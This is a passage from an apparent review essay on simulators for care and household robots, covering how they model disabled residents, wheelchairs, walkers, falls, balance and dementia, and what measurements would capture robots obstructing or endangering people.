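Ye and colleagues tested one policy from the simulator on a real person with body dimensions similar to Natalia's. The user lay on a bed with printed markers on the shoulder and elbow, so that the robot could find them, and coloured gel on the arm for it to wipe off. The robot succeeded in four of five trials, keeping its force within the 20 newtons that this user found comfortable. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%, and the count excludes failures in which the robot misread a marker. The trials show that a policy from the simulator can wipe a real arm, but they provide almost no evidence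 about the clinical measurements that distinguish RCareWorld, because the user did not match Natalia's joint limits or muscle strength.

### A wheelchair without a person

By August 2024, RCareWorld was the setting for a competition. *PhyRC*, by Ye, Silver and colleagues, proposed a contest in robot dressing and bed bathing for ICRA 2025, a large robotics conference, and 56 teams from 17 countries had signed up for its simulation phase. The dressing task uses a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, which are harder to put on someone than the open-backed gowns used in earlier research. The person's arms hang down, because people with limited mobility often can't hold them out. In the real-robot phase, a manikin replaces the person. The final dressing score is divided by the time taken, so a robot that works half as fast gets half the score. This rewards speed, which is less appropriate when dressing a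 person with stiff shoulders.

Later simulators have tended to improve one part of RCareWorld and drop another. *WheelArm-Sim* (Liu, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the wheelchair, mounting a robot arm on a powered chair so that one program can learn to control both. Users normally have to switch between driving the chair and moving the arm, which takes a lot of concentration. Liu and colleagues argue that household simulators neglect people who rely on wheelchairs, and that RCareWorld doesn't record the wheel positions and moving camera views that this kind of program needs.

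Their simulated home is a living area with a kitchen table, a coffee table, a drawer and a shelf. An operator at a keyboard drives the chair and moves the arm, 2.5 centimetres per key press, to pick up a mug or open the drawer. The team recorded 232 runs across 13 tasks, then trained a small program to predict the next position of the chair and arm, using 16 runs of fetching a bottle of mustard. At worst, its average error for the chair's position along one axis was almost a metre, even on runs it had trained on. The researchers counted a prediction as successful if it followed the general trend, so this shows that the data can train a program, but not that a chair guided by it would be safe to ride in.

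Liu and colleagues left out feeding because nobody is sitting in the simulated wheelchair. For the same reason, the simulator can't check whether a rider's knees would fit under the coffee table, whether the robot's arm would pass close to the rider's face while holding a knife, or whether the rider could reach the mustard once the robot has picked it up.

### Care scenes from a sentence

*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the building of scenes, which had been done by hand. A developer types a request such as "scratch a person's right forearm", and AI models that handle both text and images construct the scene in four stages: the person's body and posture, where the person sits or lies, where the robot stands, and how the robot moves. At each stage, one model generates a proposal and another checks it for faults. A supervising model then accepts the result, tries again or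 returns to an earlier stage. If the robot can't reach the forearm, for instance, it may be standing in the wrong place, which changing its movements wouldn't fix.

For a task in which the robot washes someone's back and legs, Wang and colleagues tested each finished scene with 100 different bodies. With every model in place, the robot could reach all its planned positions for all 100 bodies. That number fell to 57 without the supervisor and to zero without any critics.

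Wang and colleagues generated 50 scenes in nine families of tasks, including sponge bathing, itch relief, applying lotion, checking skin and massaging swollen limbs. Each scene took about five hours on a graphics processor and no manual work. The people have rigid bodies and are all sitting or lying down, and the robot's base stays still while it works. The system varies the people by choosing SMPL-X body-shape parameters at random. Wang and colleagues describe no joint limits or muscle strengths from clinical measurements, so although new scenes are easy to make, the people in them are less specific than RCareWorld's Natalia.

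Twelve people aged 18 to 35 then tried two of the tasks with a real Stretch robot. Policies trained only in the generated scenes removed 80% of the small patches stuck to participants' backs and legs and touched 79% of the markers on their forearms. In simulation the figures were 86% and 92%, though a simulated robot only had to pass within 2 centimetres of a target.

When participants moved their arm once during the scratching, the real robot touched only 63% of the markers. In simulation, a movement of 2 or 3 centimetres made no difference to the average. The real participants chose how far to move, so the two tests aren't quite the same, but the result matters for anyone with spasms or a tremor. The robot had trained only with people who kept still. Wang and colleagues say their simulator can already make its simulated people move, and suggest using this in training.

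The researchers also tried running the generated movement without the training, after estimating the person's body from one photograph. This removed only 39% of the washing patches. In three example pictures, the estimated forearm was 6 to 16 centimetres from the real one. An error in the wrong direction would have driven the tool into the person's arm, so they didn't use this method for scratching.

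### Chores around someone the robot isn't touching

The table sets the main household and care simulators side by side.

| Simulator | Kind | Home | Person and impairment | Robot's job | What happens on contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 3.0 | Household | Furnished homes | Walking adult, no impairment | Tidying, following the person | The simulator records a collision and stops |
| Virtual Community | Household and city | Buildings and streets | Walking or riding adult, no impairment described | Carrying, helping people travel | The person stops moving |
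| HomeLoop | Household | Home with networked devices | Adult who may collapse | Chores, responding to alarms | The robot plans another route |
| Assistive Gym | Care | None | Seated or lying adult with tremor, weakness or stiffness | Washing, feeding, dressing | The robot can move the person's arm, and the simulator measures the force |
| RCareWorld | Care | 16 houses, three levels of access | Six people with measured joints and muscles | Washing, feeding, dressing, opening doors | As in Assistive Gym, with optional soft tissue |
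| WheelArm-Sim | Care | One living area | None | Fetching objects from a moving wheelchair | No person to touch |
| GenPHRI | Care | Generated rooms | Seated or lying adult, random body shape | Washing, scratching, massage | The robot touches a rigid body |

In the household simulators, the robot does chores around people who can look after themselves, while in the care simulators, people have impairments or sit or lie still, and the robot's task is nearly always to touch them. Neither kind includes a robot doing chores around an impaired person it isn't handling, as in the hallway example. RCareWorld could be used to build some scenes like this, but its only real chore, lifting the toilet lid, is done with no person present.

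The nearest example is *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tests a robot control system rather than introducing a new simulator. The tests used 130 simulated homes, including 30 from RCareWorld that contain hospital beds and Hoyer lifts. A language model uses a map of the objects and people in the room to write rules for the robot, such as keeping a knife blade turned away from anyone nearby. Other rules, such as a minimum distance from people, are fixed in advance. To enforce that distance, the program checks how far the robot is from the person and changes each planned movement only as much as needed to keep it far enough away. When cooking near the care recipient, the robot kept all its rules 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it ignored them.

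This is a real advance on counting collisions, but the rules protect the person from the robot, not from the consequences of its chores. Each rule links a part of the robot to something else in the room and limits their distance, direction, speed or position. A rule can therefore keep the gripper 30 centimetres from the woman in the chair, but it cannot keep her walker within a metre of her, because neither is part of the robot. The system treats a tool in the robot's hand as part of the robot, so a rule might cover the walker while the robot is holding it, but would lapse when the robot let go. The rules also have to hold at every moment of a task. Wu and colleagues leave rules involving "eventually" or "until" for later work, but a robot would need such rules to borrow the walker and bring it back.

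The two kinds of simulator are more alike technically than they appear in the table. Zhou and colleagues built Virtual Community on the Genesis physics engine, which GenPHRI also uses. Habitat 3.0, RCareWorld and GenPHRI all use SMPL-X bodies. Wu and colleagues used both ordinary scanned homes and RCareWorld's adapted homes in one set of tests. A developer simulating the hallway could start with existing parts, but would still have to add a walker, a person who can get up and use it, and a reward that depends on whether that person can reach the walker.

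### Whose experience goes into the simulator

Some of the best details in RCareWorld came from people outside robotics. For example, it includes an arm-repositioning task because a person's arm often ends up hanging outside the wheelchair after a sling transfer, a problem that an engineer who had never watched a transfer would be unlikely to think of.

Madan and colleagues set out a procedure for collecting such knowledge. Occupational therapists and caregivers first describe, in small steps, how a human does the job. The engineers then propose a version for a robot, which the therapists and caregivers can correct on a shared website. Morgan's care shows why the steps have to include details that measurements of joint angles would not reveal. He turns towards his caregiver when he wants another bite, and solid food has to go near his lower left molar because his tongue moves so little. His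 partner, who is short, dresses him differently from his tall professional caregiver.

Convincing avatars could make it easier to develop care robots without involving disabled people. RCareWorld's builders list researchers' poor access to disabled people among the problems their simulator should ease, and a competition team can now work on bathing and dressing without meeting anyone who needs help with either. The *PhyRC* proposal uses a manikin partly to simplify ethics review. *Physical Twins* (2026) describes a machine with adjustable joint limits that a robot can push and pull in place of a patient's arm, so the earliest tests need no human subject. When people do take part, they are often young. Wang and colleagues' participants averaged 22 years old, and Wu and colleagues' were between 20 and 26.

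Recordings of care also contain little data on how residents move and respond. For *OpenRoboCare* (2025), 21 occupational therapists demonstrated 15 caregiving tasks in 315 sessions, which gives robots nearly 20 hours of expert technique to learn from. The therapists worked on mannequins, as *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying care robots, points out, and a mannequin doesn't flinch or help. *CRAB-H* also describes SONAR, a dataset with 61.7 hours of movement from nursing-home staff. The caregivers wore the sensors, so the dataset includes little of what the residents did. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a plan for care providers to teach a robot over repeated visits, which would add experience of a home setting, but again from the caregiver's side. Wu and colleagues write that the people who most need a robot's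 help are the least represented in the data.

There are good reasons to keep people out of early tests. A robot's estimate of a person's forearm may be 16 centimetres off, and repeated trials can exhaust someone who already needs an hour or more for many daily tasks. But Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, who led RCareWorld, doesn't present it as a substitute for people. In *Simulation platform RCareWorld aims to advance research in caregiving robots*, he says developers "need continuous feedback from the stakeholders" to know whether their work will succeed in real homes.

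None of this shows that simulators have reduced disabled people's part in research. Erickson and colleagues' virtual-reality study relied on young, able-bodied volunteers in 2020, so the practice predates RCareWorld. The risk of being left out is greater for groups that the simulator doesn't include. Natalia's measurements at least came from a real person with a spinal cord injury, and Morgan and his caregivers gave interviews. But a developer could invent an avatar with dementia from a textbook description and test the robot on students, without input from anyone with dementia.

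Copying real patients also raises a question of consent. *Inclusive Avatar Guidelines for People with Disabilities* (2025), written for social virtual reality, advises platforms to show behaviour such as tics only if the user wants it, and to depict canes and other equipment accurately. Both recommendations carry over to a simulator based on real patients. The guidelines also ask for all avatars to have the same abilities, so that a user with a wheelchair or crutches isn't at a disadvantage. This doesn't suit a simulator for home robots, because an avatar with a walker that moves as fast as everyone else would teach the robot that she never needs extra time.

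## Wheelchairs, walkers and falls

A robot can strand a resident or make her fall without touching her, by stopping in a corridor, leaving a box where she walks or cutting across her path. A simulator that trains robots to avoid this has to model how much room the resident needs, how she moves and what keeps her upright.

### A corridor too narrow to pass

*SAATT Nav* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) models a powered wheelchair as a circle 80 centimetres across and a walking person as a circle 60 centimetres across. If a robot 50 centimetres wide meets a resident halfway along a corridor 1.2 metres wide and pulls in against the wall, it leaves a gap of 70 centimetres. A resident on foot can get past with 10 centimetres to spare, but the wheelchair is 10 centimetres too wide, so either the robot or the wheelchair user has to back out.

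When a robot and a wheelchair user meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, the robot should usually back out, because reversing a wheelchair there is slow and the rider may not be able to see behind her. A robot that is three metres in and reverses at half a metre per second takes six seconds to back out. It would be better for the robot to wait at the end of the corridor, but to do that it must compare the gap with the width of the chair before it sets off.

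Circles are convenient for a simulator because they take up the same space whichever way they face, but a real wheelchair is longer than it is wide. If the chair and its rider's feet fill a rectangle of 80 by 120 centimetres, the corners sweep out a circle √(0.8² + 1.2²) = 1.44 metres across when the chair turns on the spot. The chair therefore cannot turn around in the 1.2-metre corridor, although the simulated circle can. A rider who went to collect a parcel that a robot had left at the far end would have to reverse all the way out.

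In *SAATT Nav*, the robot is a wheelchair moving among people who walk. The simulator can therefore train a wheelchair to avoid pedestrians, but household robots also need practice avoiding wheelchairs.

### The same room, measured by different people

Pei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Exploration*, let wheelchair users test a room before visiting it. They made full-size virtual copies of an office, a laboratory, a house and a flat from 3D scans. Each user then explored the rooms through a virtual-reality headset, as an avatar in a wheelchair.

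The avatar needs only three measurements: the greatest width of the chair, the height of its armrests and the height of the user's eyes when seated. The width determines which gaps the chair can pass through, and the armrests may stop it from rolling under a table. Eye height affects whether the user can see into a bowl on the kitchen counter, so a robot that leaves her keys in the bowl may hide them from her. The headset and hand controllers track the user's real movements, so the avatar can reach only as far as she can.

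In a study by Pei and colleagues, six wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries judged 13 tasks, such as rolling under a desk or taking milk from a counter, using photographs, a virtual tour with the camera fixed at 1.6 metres, and their own avatar. Their average confidence in their judgements was 6.68 out of 7 with the avatar, 6.35 with the tour and 5.95 with the photographs. The researchers could not take anyone to the real rooms to check whether the judgements were accurate.

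The participants' reasons are more useful to a simulator developer than the scores. Four of the six called some spaces inaccessible because they felt cramped, even where the room met Americans with Disabilities Act rules. Others objected if the chair was likely to scrape the furniture or their feet would hit a wall. All six said that something was not accessible if they had to lean or turn back to see it, and one said these movements could injure him.

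Small differences in width matter. One participant phones ahead to ask whether a door is 32 inches (81 centimetres) wide, which would leave Zhang and colleagues' chair one centimetre to spare. A wheelchair user who helped with the design pointed out that she needs more width than her chair does, because her hands are on the outside of the wheels. A robot that leaves a shoe against the door frame could stop her getting through that doorway.

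How high a wheelchair user can reach depends on how she parks. Suppose a resident's shoulder is 1 metre above the floor and her arm is 60 centimetres long. If she faces a shelf, her knees may keep her shoulder 50 centimetres away from it, and she can reach a height of 1 + √(0.6² − 0.5²) = 1.33 metres. If she parks alongside with her shoulder 30 centimetres from the shelf, she can reach 1.52 metres. One of Pei and colleagues' participants reaches sideways for this reason. In either position, she can reach no lower than 40 centimetres above the floor unless she leans, so she can't reach anything a robot drops on the floor beside her.

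*Accessibility Scout* (Huang, Froehlich and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary photographs and a language model instead of a headset. The user describes her abilities and what she wants to do in the room. The system breaks that activity into actions, predicts where she will have difficulty and marks those places on the photograph. She can correct the system, which then updates its description of her for the next room.

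In an early test, six wheelchair users compared a general list of problems with one based on their own descriptions, and all found the personal list at least as good. One said he would judge a permanent home differently from a temporary one. The test measured how useful people found the lists, and a photograph is a poor way to tell whether a wheelchair has one centimetre to spare. But a language model could help a developer decide what to check, while the simulator measures the clearance.

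The builders argue that fixed checklists can lead disabled people into danger or restrict them needlessly. A simulator with one standard wheelchair user would have both problems. The simulator should instead take each resident's measurements as input, so that the same parcel in a hallway can be harmless in one episode and a serious obstruction in the next.

### Who walks slowly, and who steps aside

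Social navigation, moving a robot among people without colliding with, blocking or alarming them, has its own simulators. The standard ones give every pedestrian the same preferred speed, as Roy and Rahman (2025) point out in *TAGA*. Their simulator draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.26, based on measurements of real pedestrians. In it, people who walk together slow to 85% of the speed of their slowest member.

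These figures suit a railway station better than a frail person's home. A resident who walks at half a metre per second is more than three standard deviations below the mean, so the simulator would produce someone that slow only about once in 1,600 pedestrians. *SocialNav* (2025) uses a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which would produce someone that slow about once in 160, unless the limits on its range exclude that speed. Wheelchair users are not always slow, however. Zhang and colleagues' powered chair can travel at 1.5 metres per second, faster than the average pedestrian in *TAGA*.

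A wrong guess about a resident's speed can cause a collision. Suppose she is two metres from the point where her path crosses the robot's. At the average speed of 1.34 metres per second, she would get there in 1.5 seconds, but at 0.5 metres per second she would take four seconds. If the robot assumes the average speed and plans to pass behind her after four seconds, it will reach the crossing point just as she does.

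The robot can correct this by measuring her speed as she walks, but it still can't tell when she will stop. If it assumes she will keep going for five seconds and she pauses to catch her breath, its forecast will be wrong by 2.5 metres. The error would be 6.7 metres for a brisk walker, but a brisk walker can more easily get out of the way.

Many simulators assume that everyone can sidestep. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each agent picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that still avoids a crash, assuming that the other agent will do half the avoiding. If a robot 50 centimetres wide and a person 60 centimetres wide are heading straight for each other, their centres must end up at least 55 centimetres apart, so each moves 27.5 centimetres sideways. If the person is holding a walker and can't sidestep, the robot moves only half the distance needed. The other common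 method, the social force model, pulls each pedestrian towards a goal and pushes her away from walls and other people, whether or not she can step sideways.

*A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) uses the collision-avoidance algorithm ORCA on the floor plans of 15 simulated homes. Its pedestrians cooperate with the robot by default, but a developer can switch this off. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes people who adapt to the robot with people who ignore it. In *SocialNav*, nobody deliberately makes way for the robot. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) makes the robot invisible to pedestrians during training, so that it learns to avoid them without any help from them.

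Training a robot among simulated people who don't make way for it helps frail residents, because the robot no longer depends on how quickly they can move. But the robot can do all the avoiding only if it has room, and the 1.2-metre corridor is too narrow. Simulated people who ignore the robot also don't represent a resident who sees it, tries to step aside and loses her balance.

Other recent work varies people's behaviour more than their mobility. In *PRISM* (2026), a single number, μ, sets how cautious each pedestrian is. As μ increases from 0 (fully aggressive) to 1 (fully cautious), the time a pedestrian looks ahead rises linearly from two seconds to ten, the distance at which they notice others from two metres to ten, and their added safety margin from zero to 15 centimetres.

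An older resident might want a wide margin but notice the robot late. No value of μ produces that combination, because the margin and the detection distance rise and fall together. The simplest change would be to let developers set them separately.

*GROVE* (2026) turns a written description into a scene with pedestrians, and offers ready-made emergency, queuing and normal scenarios. A developer could ask for a woman with a walker, but a social force model would still control how she moves. Unless that model has the right speed, width and turning limits for her, she will move like the other pedestrians. SocNav-Gym, the simulator in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), includes a hospital among its test scenes. Its pedestrians walk towards random destinations under the social force model. This does not represent patients well, since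 they may use crutches or stop to rest.

### Recognising a walker and its owner

A robot can give someone extra room or time only if it recognises that she needs it. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot to adjust its speed and route when guiding a patient with a walking frame to a treatment room. They collected more than 17,000 images at a university and a hospital, with labels that distinguish pedestrians without aids, people in wheelchairs, people being pushed in wheelchairs, people on crutches and people with walkers.

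To protect patients' privacy, the software uses only depth images, which record how far away each point is. It removes the floor, groups the remaining points into objects and looks for people in frames of different shapes. The frame for a pedestrian is 1.75 metres tall, and the frames for a wheelchair user are a quarter shorter. A neural network then labels each person. Its mean average precision, a score that combines how many people it finds with how often it labels them correctly, was 65%.

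The robot also tracks people over time, assuming that they keep moving at the same velocity. It combines each new label with earlier ones so that a single mistake has little effect. Labels can still change, for example when a patient finishes physiotherapy, hands over the crutches and gets back into a wheelchair. In one of the researchers' examples, a person on crutches disappears behind someone else and the robot's label drifts towards "pedestrian". In a home, a sofa could hide a walker in the same way. The robot would be safer if it kept allowing for the walker until it clearly saw the person walk without one.

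The dataset contains many examples of people with mobility aids. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) lists 7,649 examples of people with walking frames and 8,371 of pedestrians without aids. The dataset covers only indoor scenes, which is an advantage for a household robot, though *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) criticises it for this.

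*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) added more than 28,000 outdoor images, filmed from a four-metre pole in a Montréal car park. Its nine categories separate people walking with a walker from people resting with one, and include people pushing an empty wheelchair. The best of seven detection programs scored 49.5%, which is lower than the hospital result but averages over stricter tests of how closely the program outlines each person. At the looser setting that Vasquez and colleagues used, the highest score was 73.9%, although the two studies' images are too different for a fair comparison.

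The people in the Montréal images are all graduate students who borrowed the equipment. This matters less for recognising a walker, which looks the same whoever holds it, than for predicting how its user will move. A robot cannot learn from these images, or from the acted "old" walks in motion recordings, how someone moves when she needs the support.

Both datasets label people, so a robot trained on either one would not learn to recognise a walker standing alone in a hallway. *Thermal Detection* describes another dataset, with 5,819 images, and software that detects people and aids separately, then pairs those that are close together. This would work while a resident is using her walker, but if she leaves it in the hallway and sits down in the next room, the software might pair it with a visitor or with nobody. To know whose walker it is, the robot would have to remember who last used it.

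### Falls with and without a robot

HomeLoop's builders included falls because of a figure that more than one in four people aged 65 and over fall each year. Familiar hazards in a home include loose rugs, trailing cables, poor light and clutter on the floor. Wheelchair users in Pei and colleagues' study also look out for raised thresholds and single steps. A robot could make a home safer by clearing the floor, but its charging cable could be a hazard if left lying there.

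Falls are so common that it would be hard to tell from real homes whether robots cause them. Suppose 25% of older residents fall in a year without a robot, and 30% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 1,250 residents with a robot and 1,250 without one for a year. In a simulator, they could run the same evening with and without the robot and see whether the resident falls only when it is there. This works only if the simulated resident can lose her balance for realistic reasons.

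Much of the work on robots and falls starts once the person is on the floor. In *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017), researchers asked people to lie down in various poses and sent a patrolling robot to find them. HomeLoop tests a similar skill. A robot that finds someone quickly may save her life, but the data doesn't show how she fell.

### What keeps a person upright

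Biomechanics researchers often treat a standing person as an upside-down pendulum, with the body's mass at the top and the pivot at the feet. *Use of the margin of stability to quantify stability in pathologic gait* explains that people are hard to balance because their centre of mass is high above a small base of support, the area that the feet enclose. Someone may be about to fall even when her centre of mass is still over her feet, if it is moving fast enough.

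The extrapolated centre of mass takes this movement into account:

X = x + v / √(g / l)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v is its velocity, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and l is the length of the pendulum. *Effects of experimentally induced cervical spine mobility alteration on the postural organisation* sets l at 57.5% of body height, so l is 1 metre for someone 1.74 metres tall.

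The formula shows whether the person can stop herself without moving her feet. If she presses down with the edge of her foot, gravity slows her body as it approaches that edge. If her body is a distance d from the edge, she stops in time only if v is less than d × √(g / l), that is, if X stays inside the base. The distance from X to the edge is the margin of stability. If it is negative, she will fall unless she takes a step or grabs something.

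A small push can force a resident to step if she is already leaning forward. If a robot's push gives her a forward velocity of 0.2 metres per second, X moves forward by 0.2 / √9.81 = 0.064 metres, or about 6 centimetres. If her centre of mass was 10 centimetres behind her toes, X is still almost 4 centimetres behind them, and she can stay where she is. If she was leaning forward and her centre of mass was only 5 centimetres behind her toes, X is now more than a centimetre beyond them, and she has to step.

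Even a slow robot can do this. Suppose one weighing 30 kilograms, about the same as 1X's NEO, runs into a 60-kilogram resident near her hips at 0.6 metres per second. If the two then move together, conservation of momentum gives them a shared speed of 30 × 0.6 / 90 = 0.2 metres per second. At 2.5 metres per second, the maximum in Habitat 3.0, the same robot would move X by about 27 centimetres. The real effect would depend on whether the robot braked and where it hit her, since a blow to the shins might trip her instead.

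The formula also gives a physical reason to keep the walker nearby. While the resident grips it firmly and its feet stay put, her base of support extends to the front of the frame, perhaps 40 centimetres ahead of her. Without it, the base ends at her toes. By putting the walker in the cupboard, the robot removes most of her forward margin, even if nobody bumps into her.

A robot can also cause a fall without touching the resident. When she walks at 0.5 metres per second, X is 16 centimetres ahead of her centre of mass. If a robot cuts across her path and she has to stop at once, she needs to plant a foot or the walker at least that far ahead. Someone walking at 1.34 metres per second needs to plant a foot at least 43 centimetres ahead, but may also be able to do so much faster.

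The margin is a poor measure of frailty on its own. In ordinary forward walking, X regularly moves ahead of the supporting foot and the next step catches it, so a negative forward margin can be normal. *Detecting artificially impaired balance in human locomotion* treats a larger average sideways margin as a sign of worse balance. One likely reason is that unsteady people place their feet wider apart to protect themselves. A simulator should therefore flag sudden changes in the margin after the robot acts, rather than rank residents by their average margin.

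The formula also doesn't cover what happens once the person needs to step. Whether she regains her balance depends on how quickly she can move her foot, how strong her leg is and whether the robot has left a box where her foot has to land.

### Why a kinematic resident never stumbles

Habitat 3.0 sets a resident's position directly, so a robot's push doesn't change her velocity (v). Her extrapolated center of mass (X) and margin of stability therefore stay the same, and a light touch to someone steady looks the same in the simulation as a shove to someone about to topple.

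Without simulating the whole body, a developer could still roughly check whether a collision might make a resident fall. At each collision, the program could use the speeds and weights to estimate the push, add it to v and check whether X is still inside the base. This takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a resident holding her walker, the program would use the larger base. The check wouldn't simulate the fall itself, but it would distinguish between the two collisions.

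Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) simulate each pedestrian's whole body in *NavIsaacLab*. They compare eight social-navigation simulators, including their own, and list five as kinematic. In their simulator, motors at 24 joints move each pedestrian according to the laws of physics. The policy controlling the motors learned to walk, run, turn and sidestep by imitating 2,848 motion clips.

These pedestrians can fall. Their fall rate was 5.0% when the social force model planned their routes, and 1.1% when a generator trained on recorded movement planned smoother routes for the same bodies. The researchers treat falls as a reliability problem in the pedestrian model, which makes sense if the aim is a crowd that keeps walking. But the comparison also shows that an awkward route can bring down a simulated body that would otherwise have stayed upright, and a robot creates such a route when it forces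 a resident to swerve.

The falls don't yet represent frail people. The motion clips come from AMASS, the archive that supplied Anny's poses. Even for ordinary pedestrians, the policy failed to follow about a third of the clips closely enough. Developers could weaken the joints, as in Assistive Gym, but they would then need to retrain the policy and check whether it stumbles as a frail person would. Xia and colleagues plan to add different clothing and body types, more kinds of robot and more test scenes, but they don't mention strength, gait or mobility aids.

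Bodies that obey physics are also slow to simulate. With 64 pedestrians and no robots, *NavIsaacLab* simulated about 175 pedestrian steps a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 200 million steps that Habitat 3.0's robot needed to learn to follow someone would take 13 days, compared with about 47 hours in Habitat 3.0. The two figures come from different machines and set-ups, so the comparison is rough. A developer could save time by training the robot mostly with kinematic residents and using physics-based ones for the final tests.

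The robot in *NavIsaacLab* loses 20 points of reward for a collision, whether it hits a pedestrian or a piece of furniture, so it has little incentive to be especially careful around people.

### Measuring the harm

Tests with real people can miss the same problems. For *RESONATE* (2026), Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues ran a robot past volunteers 320 times in an area of 4 by 5 metres. All 30 volunteers were between 20 and 40. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without a collision, so a robot could succeed even if it made a wheelchair user reverse out of its way. The researchers also measured the robot's distance from people and asked the volunteers to rate it, which would catch some rude behaviour. They counted the robot's changes of heading but not the volunteers'.

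Their cameras tracked the volunteers to within millimetres, so the recordings could also show how far each person had to swerve. Measurements like this are even easier to make in a household simulator. The table lists four that would suit residents with mobility aids.

| Measurement | What the simulator would calculate | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Path blocked | How long the robot, or something it put down, leaves the resident without a usable route to the toilet, the telephone or the front door | Width, length and turning space of her wheelchair or walker |
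| Aid moved out of reach | How long the robot keeps her aid, or leaves it, where she can't take hold of it | Who owns the aid, and how far she can reach from her seat |
| Object left underfoot | How many objects the robot leaves on her usual routes, and how high they are | Her routes, and what her feet or wheels can clear |
| Forced step or turn | How often the robot makes her stop suddenly, swerve or take an extra step | Her intended path, her speed and her margin of stability |

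The simulator should compare each result with a run that has no robot, so that it doesn't count a doorway that was always too narrow as the robot's fault. It should also measure how long a walker is out of place. Moving a walker for 20 seconds to mop may be reasonable, but leaving it in a cupboard for five minutes is harder to justify, even if the resident happens not to get up.

Of the four measurements, only the forced step needs a model of balance. Habitat 3.0 could calculate the other three from positions and sizes once a developer had added the mobility aids, a seated reach and a record of who owns what.

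If the robot loses too many points for blocking a corridor, it may learn never to enter one, just as the dressing robot with the strong force penalty held the gown out of reach. A penalty can also be too small to matter. Suppose the robot loses 0.01 points for each second that the walker is out of its owner's reach. If it leaves the walker in the cupboard for five minutes, it loses 3 points, so c in the hallway sum is 3. If d is still 0.1, a robot that can't tell the homes apart will learn to park the walker beside the chair only if the walker's owner appears in more than one episode in 30.

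## Dementia, hearing loss and low vision

A resident with early dementia, hearing loss or low vision may walk and reach as well as the humanoid in Habitat 3.0. But she can have trouble if a robot moves her pills and she doesn't see it, hear about it or remember it. Changing the humanoid's body would not reproduce this problem, so the simulator needs to model what she perceives, remembers and intends to do.

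### What the resident believes about her home

The simulated person in *COOPERA* always knows where everything is. If the robot moves the telephone, she can walk straight to its new place, whereas a real resident would go to where she thinks it is.

To represent a resident with dementia and hearing loss, a simulator could store where each object is and, separately, where she believes it is. She would plan her movements from her beliefs, which would change only when she saw, heard about or forgot something. Suppose the robot tells her it has moved the telephone to the kitchen. If she has a 70% chance of hearing the message and a 50% chance of remembering it ten minutes later, she will know where to look only 35% of the time. A louder robot could raise that to 50% at most.

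The resident's intentions matter too. A pair of shoes in the hall may be clutter, or she may have put them there because she is about to go out.

### Scripts, planners, behaviour trees and language models

The simplest way to simulate a person's behaviour is to write a script. In VirtualHome, each line names an action, an object and the object's number, such as "walk, fridge, 152". The simulator carries out the lines in order and updates the home after each one. A scripted person can't answer a robot, and she forgets a step only if the script leaves it out.

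*Smart Help* (2024) controls a simulated person in AI2-THOR with a planner, which works out the steps needed to reach a goal. Her actions can fail because of a disability. She may be unable to lift a heavy object, and the robot has to infer what she wants and where she needs help. The simulator also records which objects she can see, so a developer could represent low vision by hiding more of them from her. Dementia, by contrast, often leads a person to succeed at the wrong action, such as putting the telephone in the fridge.

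Behaviour trees, which RCareWorld also offers, can simulate a resident's mistakes. Tanaka, Kudo and Kimura (2023), in *Sensor Data Simulation for Anomaly Detection of the Elderly Living Alone*, describe an earlier simulator that used behaviour trees to produce errors typical of mild Alzheimer's disease, such as leaving out a step, repeating one or doing steps in the wrong order. They add that these errors sometimes occurred unrealistically often or rarely.

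A developer can describe a resident and her situation to a language model, which then generates what she says and does next. The simulated resident can respond to anything the robot says, but the developer can't set exactly how often she forgets.

### What dementia would have to change

*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of Alzheimer's disease, based on material from the Alzheimer's Association and the Mayo Clinic. In the early stage, people mostly manage their own basic care but may repeat themselves and misplace things. In the middle stage, they may lose track of time and place, wander, become suspicious or refuse care. They may also experience "sundowning", which is confusion or agitation that gets worse late in the day. In the late stage, they speak little, start few activities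 and depend on others for basic care.

The table sets out six behaviours that matter to a household robot.

| Behaviour | Source | What the simulator would have to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests | Gangaraju and colleagues, early stage | How soon she asks again after an answer |
| Misplaced objects | Gangaraju and colleagues, early stage | Where she leaves things and where she thinks she left them |
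| Night-time wandering | Gangaraju and colleagues, middle stage (wandering and sundowning) | When she gets up, where she goes and whether she remembers why |
| Appliances left on | Tanaka and colleagues | Which appliance she forgets and when she notices |
| Failure to recognise the robot | Neither | Whether she knows what it is, and how she reacts if she doesn't |
| Consent given and then forgotten | Neither | How long she remembers agreeing, and whether she still agrees |

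Memory loss and suspicion could plausibly cause the last two behaviours, but neither source describes them. Clinicians, families and people with dementia would have to say how often these behaviours happen and what they look like.

The stages also cover only Alzheimer's disease. Gangaraju and colleagues left out other dementias because their effects on behaviour and communication differ.

### An unheard warning and a moved chair

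A robot's warning helps only if the resident hears it, understands it and has time to act. In open space, speech gets about 6 decibels quieter each time the distance doubles. A robot's voice that measures 60 decibels at one metre would measure about 48 decibels at four metres, though echoes in a room reduce the drop.

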